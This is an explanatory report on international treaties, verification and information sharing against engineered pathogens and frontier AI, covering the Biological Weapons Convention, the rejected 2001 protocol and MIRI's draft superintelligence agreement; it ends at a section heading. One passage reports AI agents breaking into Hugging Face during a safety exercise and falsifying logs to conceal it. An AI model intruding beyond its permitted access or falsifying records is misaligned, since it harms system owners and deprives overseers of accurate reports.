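# International cooperation and intelligence against engineered pathogens and dangerous AI

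## Why these threats cross borders, and what governments disagree about

An engineered pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other infectious agent that people have deliberately altered. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a few companies train in large data centres. Either can do harm far from the laboratory or company that made it. Specialists in biological security now discuss the two together because AI systems have become useful to biologists and might also become useful to people who want to cause an epidemic.

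A government can regulate laboratories and companies on its own territory but not abroad. The governments that met at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023 declared that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes that declaration and argues that states have a legal obligation to act. Governments had recognized the same problem with biological weapons by 1972, the date of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. The BWC has no staff of its own to inspect sites.

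On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence and leaves older documents unchanged, so both terms cover the same systems (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

### Three routes across a border

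Contagion is the oldest way these threats cross borders. Travellers carry an infection abroad before anyone has a reason to stop them, and each new case can start others. A new pathogen can reach several continents within weeks, according to *Rebuilding Trust in Global Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND. A pathogen spreads the same way whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises discussions at a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where specialists expected future pandemics of all three origins.

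Copying is harder to stop because nothing physical has to move, and nobody can recall a copy once it is abroad. A laboratory method can be sent as a document, and a genetic sequence, the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA or RNA, can be sent as a text file. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called "weights", that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others guard their weights, which could still be stolen. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want any scheme of international checks to protect models, data and code from theft.

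Governments still need pathogen sequence data to be copied across borders, because laboratories use the data to design tests and vaccines and need them quickly from whichever country has the first cases. RAND warns that the trust behind this sharing is breaking down as countries increasingly decide what to share, and with whom, on the basis of strategic rivalry.

AI agents are the newest way these threats cross borders. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs or logging in to websites, to complete a task with little human direction. An agent running on a server in one country can reach a poorly defended machine in any other. VOA, the US government's overseas broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide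 what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The victim of such an intrusion may be unable to tell whether it was an accident or an attack, and that uncertainty is itself dangerous if the agent came from a rival's territory.

A company may also train an AI model in one country, rent servers for it in a second and sell it to customers in a third, so each country's regulator sees only part of the operation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that countries can coordinate without making their rules identical, but that they have to attend to the gaps that open when development, deployment and use cross borders.

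### Protection and its weakest participant

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it once it exists, whether or not they paid. The usual assumption is that contributions add up: if ten people give more, there is more of the good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some goods work differently. Under his weakest-link rule the amount available to everyone is the smallest individual contribution:

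X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Under his best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines how much of the public good everyone gets. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* retells his illustration of the weakest link, an island whose residents build dykes against the sea. Water comes in over the lowest dyke, so that dyke determines how well the whole island is protected. The article also gives the examples of smallpox and polio, since a virus that still circulates in one country can return to all the others.

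The following example, with invented numbers, tests how well this fits laboratories. States A and B each have one laboratory that handles a dangerous virus, and an escape from either would reach both populations. A careful laboratory has a 0.1% chance of an escape each year, and a careless one has a 2% chance.

- If both are careful, the yearly chance of at least one escape is 1 − (0.999 × 0.999), about 0.2%.
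- If A is careful and B is careless, it is 1 − (0.999 × 0.98), about 2.1%.
- If A now spends a fortune and makes its own laboratory perfect, the chance falls only to 2.0%.

B's carelessness sets a minimum level of risk that A cannot reduce by any effort at home. A would do far better to spend the money on B's laboratory. The economist Scott Barrett similarly argues in *Why Cooperate?* that where failed states are the weak links, every other country has its own reason to help them become stable.

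Unlike in the dyke example, A's care still made a difference. It halved the chance of an escape, which would have been about 4% if A had been careless too. Accident risks roughly add up, so the weakest participant limits how safe the others can become, but their efforts still reduce the risk. Think Global Health, a health-policy magazine, criticizes "fortress strategies", in which a country pays for containment at home and cuts its funding for preparedness abroad, because public safety is only as strong as the weakest link in the global chain. This is about right as a description of how safe a country can ever become alone, but too strong if applied to every precaution, as the laboratory example shows.

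In outbreak surveillance, a weak link does real damage because a disease can spread unnoticed from places where nobody is looking for it. Joshua Michaud describes country-level surveillance as generally weak and attributes this to a collective action problem, in which countries that act individually fail to achieve the coordination that would benefit them all. As a result, pandemics are recognized late. Inventing a vaccine is closer to Hirshleifer's best shot, since one successful laboratory can supply the world. Intelligence can work the same way, since a single service that uncovers a plot can warn other countries. How much a country needs others therefore depends on which kind of protection it wants.

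The same reasoning applies to AI developers as to laboratories, but competition changes the incentives. Suppose country A makes its companies test every model thoroughly before release, and country B lets its companies hurry. A is still exposed to harm from B's models, and it also falls behind in a technology with military and commercial value. Baker and colleagues say this is why states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can trust others to do the same.

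That refusal can arise in two different situations. In the first, each state would be careful if it knew that the other was, so good evidence of the other's conduct would be enough. In the second, each state does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a world in which both were careful. This second situation is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* treats as a foundational barrier to cooperation wherever no third party can enforce a bargain. To solve it, the parties need some penalty for breaking the deal as well as evidence of each other's conduct.

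### Pathogens and AI models as objects of control

Both technologies are dual use, meaning the same knowledge, equipment or software can serve peaceful or harmful ends. The Livermore participants saw little difference between research for weapons and research for vaccines and defence. An AI model that finds flaws in software is useful both to engineers who repair them and to intruders. Private companies hold much of the expertise in both fields, so a government that signs an agreement is partly promising how firms it does not run will behave. Buchanan and colleagues propose a biotechnology trade association as a first step, to give the private sector a representative. Both fields also move quickly. The Livermore participants thought that oversight rules for biology date from a slower, more centralised kind of science that no longer exists.

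The physical differences matter more to anyone who has to write or check an agreement. A pathogen replicates, so a small amount can become a large amount with equipment that ordinary hospitals and universities own, and a building that contains this equipment looks like any other laboratory. Training a frontier model takes hardware on an industrial scale, which inspectors can count. The large-scale computing that Baker and colleagues think states could oversee involves thousands of specialised chips working for several months, and it draws so much electricity that they include power meters among their proposed monitoring devices.

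That advantage weakens once training ends, because the finished model is a file and running one copy takes much less hardware than training it did. Controls on compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, are therefore most effective before a developer releases a model or someone steals it. People who want a biological weapon are limited more by skill than by hardware. The Livermore participants stressed that producing an agent is only part of the work, and they judged that the full task would probably remain too difficult for individuals or small apocalyptic groups.

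New pathogens also arise naturally, so almost any outbreak could have an innocent explanation, and a government that caused one can claim that it was natural. Every frontier AI model, by contrast, has a developer who trained it, though it may take time to work out who later misused it or whether an agent strayed from its task unprompted.

Governments also regard biological weapons and frontier AI differently. According to the Livermore participants, states that have biological weapons almost never acknowledge it, even by implication. Governments want frontier AI and are proud of it, and Trump's order on terminology refers to its "limitless opportunities". An AI agreement would therefore have to restrain an activity that its members are eager to pursue, whereas the BWC forbids weapons that all its members disown.

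AI tools now also speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, and they can help to detect an outbreak and trace its source. FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, wrote that AI applied to biotechnology could make the next pandemic far less deadly or vastly more so. Specialists still dispute how much uplift AI gives, meaning how much it improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, but the possibility has already brought biology into proposals for AI rules. One rule that Baker and colleagues use as an example would require developers to test how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale release.

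### The vocabulary of agreements

A *treaty*, such as the BWC, is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Treaties often begin with a *declaration*, a state's own report of its facilities or activities, such as a list of all data centres above a certain size. Others may then check the declaration. An *undeclared facility* is a laboratory or data centre that a state should have reported but did not.

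*Verification* is the process of judging whether another party is keeping an agreement. For example, an inspector might repeat part of a declared training run on trusted computers to check whether it produces the declared model. Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that declared activity follows the rules and confirming that no undeclared activity exists. The same division applies to biology, where finding no violations at declared sites does not rule out violations at undeclared ones.

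*Confidence-building measures* are reports and visits meant to reduce suspicion without proving compliance. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggested to a panel that the US–China talks on AI could serve as one. The talks are meant to produce a channel for reporting dangerous incidents.

*National technical means* are a state's own tools for monitoring other states remotely, such as satellites and signals interception, when it uses them to check compliance with a treaty. For example, a state can photograph a large new data centre by satellite without anyone's permission. The photograph shows the building but not what happens inside it, and Baker and colleagues treat such pictures only as a supplement to stronger methods.

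*Attribution* means working out who caused an outbreak, attack or incident. Australia's statement about its health portal was an attribution. Biological cases are usually harder to attribute because the victim may not realise at first that an attack has taken place.

### Four positions

People who accept everything above still draw four different policies from it.

Supporters of binding treaties with inspections think states will restrain themselves only when they can see their rivals doing the same. Domestic law cannot achieve this, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives three reasons: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, the harms cross borders, and competition between states leads them to neglect safety. In biology, the equivalent step is to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons, which has never had them.

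Others favor sharing information without inspections. They argue that rivals will not open their most sensitive sites, but that each still benefits from hearing early about the other's outbreaks and accidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety.

People who put national and allied intelligence first distrust declarations because each government writes its own. They argue that a government planning to violate a treaty will sign it and leave the important site off its list. They consider it safest for a country to gather intelligence itself and with trusted allies, which doesn't require a rival's consent.

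Advocates of supply controls and deterrence would rather make attacks harder by keeping scarce inputs, above all advanced chips, away from those who might misuse them, and discourage attackers by making them expect exposure and punishment. The United States already uses supply controls. It tightened China's access to AI technology days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

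Few people hold only one of these views. Baker and colleagues, for example, include national intelligence among their six layers for verifying agreements. In the same month as the new chip restrictions, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promoted an exchange with China on how to test advanced models, while warning that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The disagreement is mostly about which measure to rely on when the others fail, and where to use limited money and goodwill. It can be divided into five questions.

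1. Are states or small groups the main danger? States sign treaties and own buildings that satellites can photograph. A small group does neither, so anyone who fears small groups most will expect less from a treaty and more from policing and control of supplies.

2. Can anyone check compliance with a ban on biological weapons? In the judgement of Buchanan and colleagues, the BWC has proved "incapable of dealing with suspicions about compliance by its most powerful members". One can blame the missing inspectorate for that, or one can blame biology itself, where defence and offence look alike, and in that case inspectors would help less.

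3. Can anyone check compliance with limits on AI? Baker and colleagues believe that states eventually could. They add that cheats will probably be able to get around the methods built on chips and monitoring devices until research on them has advanced substantially, and AI developers are not waiting for that research.

4. How well does intelligence find hidden programmes? A good record would make treaties safer to sign and threats of punishment more believable. A poor one would undermine both, and also the case for relying on intelligence alone, since an agency cannot list what it has missed.

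5. Can governments with conflicting interests reach an agreement and keep it? After Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI, and gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) recorded. An optimist can call that a beginning. McGuire had already suggested, after the two leaders' September summit, that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

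## The case for binding treaties with inspections

The case for binding treaties starts from the point that a government gains little by holding back alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give rough estimates for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that AI much cleverer than people could cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, they estimate that the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

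A leader who wants to go slowly would therefore give up an advantage and gain only a short delay. Supporters want binding rules as well as inspections, because without an agreed rule, inspectors can report what they see but cannot call it a violation.

One apparent counterexample is President Nixon's unconditional renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. He evidently thought the United States could do without them. The Soviet Union later signed the BWC but secretly kept a weapons programme. So a state may disarm alone when it doesn't much value the weapon, but its example won't necessarily persuade a rival. Few governments think they could do without frontier AI.

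### The inspectorates that supporters want to copy

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has its own inspectors. Members must declare the plants where they have made chemical weapons. They have declared 97, and inspectors have confirmed that most have been destroyed, according to Scher and colleagues. Any member may also request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory if it suspects a violation.

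The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that keep material and equipment in place. Since 1997 it has also had a model agreement under which inspectors may look for undeclared material. The agency also uses intelligence from other governments, as it did before asking for a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production.

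Both systems start from a list that must include every lawful site. An unlisted site is therefore suspicious in itself, and inspectors can ask questions before they know what anyone makes there. Anyone who cheats then has to hide the whole building as well as the work inside it.

Scher and colleagues present these precedents as evidence that governments can agree to such arrangements, not that the arrangements will work for AI. The nuclear record is itself mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built bombs, and North Korea joined and then left.

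### What the BWC requires

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It has 189 members, according to the United Nations disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty has only fifteen articles, and NTI's *BTWC Text* reproduces them all.

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as well as weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Whether an agent is banned depends on its purpose, so a culture that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory may be unlawful in a military one. This lets the treaty cover agents that nobody had thought of in 1972, but an inspector must do more than identify a microbe to establish a violation.

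Article II of the Biological Weapons Convention gave members nine months to destroy their biological weapons stocks or divert them to peaceful use. Article III forbids members to help anyone else get such weapons, and Article IV obliges them to enforce the ban at home. In return for renouncing the weapons, members have a right under Article X to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology.

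The Biological Weapons Convention has few provisions for suspected violations. Under Article V, members consult one another. Under Article VI, a member that thinks another is violating the treaty may complain to the UN Security Council, with "all possible evidence". The treaty has no inspectorate, so the accuser has to collect that evidence itself. The Council may then investigate, and treaty members must cooperate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision. Those five include the United States, Russia and Britain, which look after the treaty's documents.

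This weakness came from a bargain with the Soviet Union. Britain's original proposal included provisions for checking compliance, but in 1971 the Soviet Union said it would support the treaty only if they were removed. The United States and Britain agreed because they wanted the Soviet Union to join. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, also blames American haste. It says the United States and the Soviet Union removed many strong points of the British drafts in private talks between April and August 1971, because Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted almost any treaty finished quickly. Cross (2021) instead stresses that American officials thought the Soviet Union would never accept inspectors on its soil. James Leonard, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, called it a "gentleman's agreement".

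These explanations are compatible, and neither includes a finding that inspectors would have been useless. The Soviet violation is therefore evidence against treaties without inspections, but it leaves open how well a treaty with inspections would have worked.

### The protocol of 1995 to 2001

In 1994 the members set up an Ad Hoc Group, open to all of them, to repair this. Its mandate was to consider measures "including possible verification measures" and draft proposals for a legally binding instrument (Dando and Whitby, 2025). The resulting protocol would have bound only the states that joined it. Negotiations began in 1995, when the CWC was open for signature and hopes for inspection were high.

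Six years of negotiation produced a 343-page draft, full of brackets marking disputed wording. In March 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise that had four main parts.

1. Declarations. Each member would report certain kinds of site and activity, including biodefence work and work with listed dangerous agents. Many ordinary biological laboratories would fall outside the categories and could lawfully stay off the list.

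2. Visits. Inspectors would go to a random selection of declared sites, without accusing anyone, to see whether the declarations were accurate. The host could protect commercial and military secrets.

3. Challenge investigations. A member with a specific suspicion could ask for an inquiry, either at a particular facility or in the field, for example after a disease outbreak that looked unnatural.

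4. A permanent organisation. Its staff would receive the declarations and carry out the visits and investigations, as the chemical inspectorate does under the CWC.

Declarations, visits and investigations were meant to support one another. Visits would make it risky to file a false declaration, and accurate declarations would make odd activity elsewhere easier to notice. Investigators could then follow up a suspicion wherever it led. The aim was to make a government considering cheating less sure it could hide the work, though nobody expected the system to provide certainty.

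### Why the United States refused

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the group that his government could not accept the text even with changes. In his speech, published by the U.S. State Department as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he mainly argued that the chemical model does not fit biology. A limited number of plants produce the ingredients for chemical weapons, and these plants have recognisable features because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. But almost any biological facility of some size could be turned to weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and said that they often opened, closed and moved.

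As a result, he argued, members would declare an almost random selection of sites and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Some invented numbers show the force of this. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant laboratories, declares 500 of them and receives 50 visits a year. The chance that a laboratory picked at random gets a visit is

(500 ÷ 10,000) × (50 ÷ 500) = 0.5%

A cheat could do better still by putting the weapons work in a laboratory outside the categories that must be declared, which would never receive a routine visit. Leaving that laboratory undeclared would break no rules, so it would not raise the suspicion that an unlisted chemical plant does. Mahley added that most visits would be to countries with a lot of biotechnology, which were the least likely to be making weapons.

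Mahley also argued that inspections carried risks. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, and inspectors might learn its secrets. Companies could lose secrets too, since a plant's capacity shows how big a market its owner expects. If a company used its right to conceal things from inspectors, rivals could present that as a sign of guilt. Lighter inspections would find nothing, while more intrusive ones would expose more secrets. Mahley said that his government had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give useful, accurate or complete information. His speech gives only the study's conclusion, so outsiders cannot check the claim that most of his argument depends on.

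Other complaints concerned the bargaining itself. Some delegations saw members' joint controls on exports of biological equipment as a breach of Article X's promise of free exchange, and wanted them abolished. The United States refused to give them up. Mahley also said that parts of the text would keep the US Senate from approving it.

The speech shocked delegates because it rejected both the draft and the whole idea of a binding protocol. According to the Acronym Institute, some fifty countries, nearly all the participants, had already spoken about concluding the talks. The institute also reported that some delegates suspected others had felt free to praise the text because they expected Washington to block it. India's ambassador, Rakesh Sood, still hoped that day to conclude a protocol (Sood 2001, *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*). The European Union expressed regret the next day.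 Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called the decision a severe blow to more than six years of work.

Defenders of the draft protocol supported it without claiming that it was good at finding weapons. At a congressional hearing on 10 July 2001, Leonard, who had negotiated the 1972 convention, conceded that the draft had clear imperfections but thought American security would still gain from completing it. He was comparing it with having nothing, whereas Mahley, who also testified (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001), compared it with a system that could expose a hidden programme. Rosenberg, criticising Washington's response in *Allergic Reaction*, points out that the lack of any means of checking compliance had been recognised as a weakness almost from the start, and that American politicians of both parties had long supported strengthening the ban.

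The sampling argument is convincing against random visits but much weaker against challenge investigations, which target suspected violations. Mahley called the ability to examine disease outbreaks important and objected when others tried to restrict it. That supported a narrower protocol, which he could have asked for. A narrower protocol might also have failed, since the dispute over export controls would have remained.

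Nobody has revived the draft, though a working group set up in 2022 covers compliance and verification among other topics. Dando and Whitby still think a stronger BWC will probably need declarations, visits and inspections like the CWC's, but they admit that such a change is unlikely soon. Revill (2024), in *Possible Models of BWC Verification*, replies that this traditional design is only one option, and that others might cost less and better suit members' concerns.

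### MIRI's draft agreement for AI

AI has no treaty comparable to the BWC. The most detailed proposal for one is a draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Like the BWC, it has fifteen articles. It borrows heavily from the nuclear and chemical treaties and goes much further than either.

Article I would forbid members to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, or to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is much narrower than that of "Super Intelligence" in Trump's order on terminology. Since nobody can tell in advance which model would meet the definition, the draft treats any large unauthorised project as an attempt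 to build superintelligence.

Article III would create an Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, and a technical body under a director-general. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

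Articles IV and V contain the numbers. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and an H100 is an Nvidia chip that AI companies have widely used for training.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval beforehand and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
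| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only at declared, monitored sites |

The ban would immediately rule out training runs of a size that developers already carry out. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code and give supervised access to its data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

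The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second if half their capacity goes to useful work. The time they need is the size of the run divided by that speed:

- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) is about 630,000 seconds, or one week.
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) is about 63 million seconds, or two years.

Someone with an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could easily exceed the lower threshold, but would need a very long time to reach the banned level. Members would have 120 days to move larger clusters to declared sites. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

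Article VI extends monitoring to chip factories, so that new chips are recorded from the start, and Article VII puts inspectors, cameras and power meters in the data centres. If the technical body cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator has to switch those chips off.

Better training methods would undermine all these figures. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two such years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take a ninth of that, and the sixteen chips could train it in under three months instead of two years. Article VIII therefore restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, with exceptions for specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers and for auditors inside selected organisations. Scher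 and colleagues dislike restricting research, but think limits on computing would fail without it. The research restrictions are probably the most intrusive part of the plan and the hardest to check, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on an unfamiliar approach.

Article X explicitly relies on members' own intelligence. Members could watch one another with satellites and intercepted signals, and would be barred from interfering with such monitoring. They would send what they find to the technical body, which would pass everything it holds to Washington and Beijing. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. The Council could order inspections of suspected sites up to twenty times a year in each country, and a site would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the order.

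The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so either founding member could block an inspection of itself. Complaints under the BWC go to the Security Council, where a permanent member can likewise block an investigation of itself. To address this, the draft would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, but the system would then depend on national intelligence in the case that matters most.

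Under Article XI, a member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain, after which the Council may demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including computer sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member with credible evidence could act against members or non-members, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards by consensus, so a Council member that had ordered a strike could veto the Council's finding on it.

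The last three articles cover tests of permitted models, amendments and withdrawal. To withdraw, a state would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the BWC, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

### Proposals that ask for less

Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for this agreement, and they propose reaching it in stages, starting with joint declarations and confidential reports between Washington and Beijing. Most other calls for international limits would fit somewhere along that path. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which prominent scientists and political figures launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI system should do or be used for, with robust enforcement. It left negotiators to choose the red lines and decide how to check compliance. A separate statement the following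 month, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has the same aim as MIRI's proposal but does not include treaty articles.

People inside the industry have been more cautious. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published by AI company employees in July 2026, asks for less than MIRI's halt. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, the only one that doesn't require a rival's consent. Embedded evaluators can see roughly what inspectors could, but a company that admits them voluntarily can also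 send them away. The other two steps raise the problem of who slows down first, which a treaty is supposed to solve.

### Does a treaty bind only the honest?

Critics say that honest states would obey a treaty and dishonest ones would sign it and cheat, leaving the honest worse off than before. Supporters answer that inspections can discourage cheating without catching every cheat. Let p be the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss if caught. Cheating pays on average only if

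(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G ÷ (G + L)

To deter cheating, inspectors have to catch 90% of violations if the gain from getting away with one is nine times the loss from being caught, but only 10% if the loss is nine times the gain.

This helps to explain why people disagree so much about AI. No realistic inspection will deter a ruler who expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance, because he sees an enormous gain. A ruler who agrees with MIRI that it would kill him too sees nothing to gain, and mainly wants to know that others won't try to build it. The treaty works best among governments that already share MIRI's fears, which MIRI itself treats as a condition of political support.

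The chance of detection also differs between the two fields. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, so inspectors can check declarations against sales records. No supplier dominates biology in the same way. The objection is therefore stronger against a biological inspectorate than against one that counts chips, though it keeps much of its force when the forbidden activity is small-scale AI research.

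Detecting violations is also not enough to stop a state that cheats openly. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. MIRI's draft would use the threat of force against such states, but a threat to bomb data centres is hard to believe when their owner has nuclear weapons, as both founding members of the Council do.

### Would an inspectorate hold too much power?

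The technical body MIRI proposes would know where the world's large AI clusters are, and could pause training runs and decide which research is lawful. Governments would track scientists who had committed no crime. Anyone worried about authoritarian rule has reason to worry about these powers, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse them.

Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in existence, with little public oversight. They also note that the US government already inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Under the draft, inspectors may not carry data out of a training site, and the Council can dismiss the director-general. The authors suggest narrow legal powers and transparency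 to guard against abuses at home, but mostly leave the details to national law.

The comparison will persuade people who think superintelligence is both near and controllable by a few. For everyone else, the draft replaces a speculative concentration of power with a definite one. Its safeguards also protect the Council's members much better than anyone else. Under MIRI's Article XIV, amendments take effect once the Council agrees, and other members may only make recommendations, whereas an amendment to the BWC binds only the states that accept it. India or France could join MIRI's treaty on one set of terms, be bound by another, and have to give up its large AI clusters to leave. Both countries could ask for Council seats, and the draft allows the Council to grant them, but every new seat adds a veto over inspections.

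The biological protocol raised the same worry in a milder form, because it tried to control much less. Its organisation would have had no say over what scientists could study, and Mahley feared leaked secrets and malicious accusations.

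## The case for sharing information without binding inspections

People who favour sharing information without inspections want governments to share more of what they already tell one another, and to share it sooner. Not every kind of exchange raises the fear of leaked secrets that helped to defeat the biological protocol.

Supporters' best argument is that a warning is useful whether or not anyone has cheated. A company designing a vaccine needs the same genetic sequence whether the virus came from a bat, an accident or a weapons programme. Doctors abroad can start looking for cases before anyone has settled who is to blame.

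The value of a warning depends on how fast the harm grows. If cases double every d days, a delay of t days multiplies them by 2^(t/d). In a hypothetical outbreak that doubles every five days, a ten-day delay means four times as many cases, and a twenty-day delay sixteen times as many. Software flaws may leave even less time. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That is a politician's round figure, but even if the real gap is a hundred times longer, a warning that takes two months will usually come too late.

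Supporters also argue that states will share facts long before they accept inspectors. The BWC's history supports this. Its members have never agreed on inspections, but in 1986 they agreed to report to one another every year, and many more of them do so now than at the start. There is less evidence for the further claim that the habit of exchanging information makes stronger agreements possible later.

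### Yearly returns under the BWC

The BWC's official confidence-building measures are yearly reports, which diplomats call returns. Each member should send one for the previous calendar year by 15 April. The six forms cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, publication of research, national laws, past weapons or defence programmes, and vaccine factories. The returns go to a four-person support unit in Geneva, which distributes them and helps members fill them in but does not check them.

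A record 113 members, or about 60%, filed in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had filed for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Many file late. The head of the unit told members in August 2025 that only 67 had met that year's deadline, up from 39 in 2020. Over the same period, the number that had never filed fell from 62 to 35, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2025).

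A missing return is weak evidence that a state has something to hide, because most missing returns probably have ordinary explanations. Some officials who prepare the returns have no legal power to demand information from other ministries, and a third of the preparers the unit polled spent more than two weeks on the work. CBW Events (2025), a British publisher that reports on BWC meetings, recorded that Bhutan told the other members the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not political will, and that other delegations agreed.

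Few people read the returns that do arrive. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit asked roughly 60 officials responsible for returns whether they looked at those from other countries. Only about four of them (7%) did so regularly, while 29% never did and 30% hardly ever did. Their colleagues in other departments probably read even fewer. Outside researchers might have more time, but only governments could see about 65% of the 2025 returns. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, call the system promising but find that low participation, doubts about accuracy, restricted access and a shortage of analysis have limited it.

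Even a carefully read return can't show that a state is complying with the treaty, and the unit's head reminded members that returns are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification. Returns have a more modest use, because preparing one makes ministries that rarely speak to each other find out what work is going on in their own country, as CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) points out.

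Working out what states ought to know about one another is useful preparation for verification, as CBW Events also argues, but some members regard voluntary measures as a distraction from binding ones. The forms for the returns have hardly changed since 1991. Members discussed improving them in February 2026 but reached no conclusion, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). They have also yet to agree on proposals for bodies to review new science and arrange assistance. After almost forty years of returns, the BWC has no inspectors. Export controls and commercial secrecy explain much of that, so the returns may not have done any harm, but their record doesn't show that exchanging information leads to inspections.

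### Outbreak reports under the International Health Regulations

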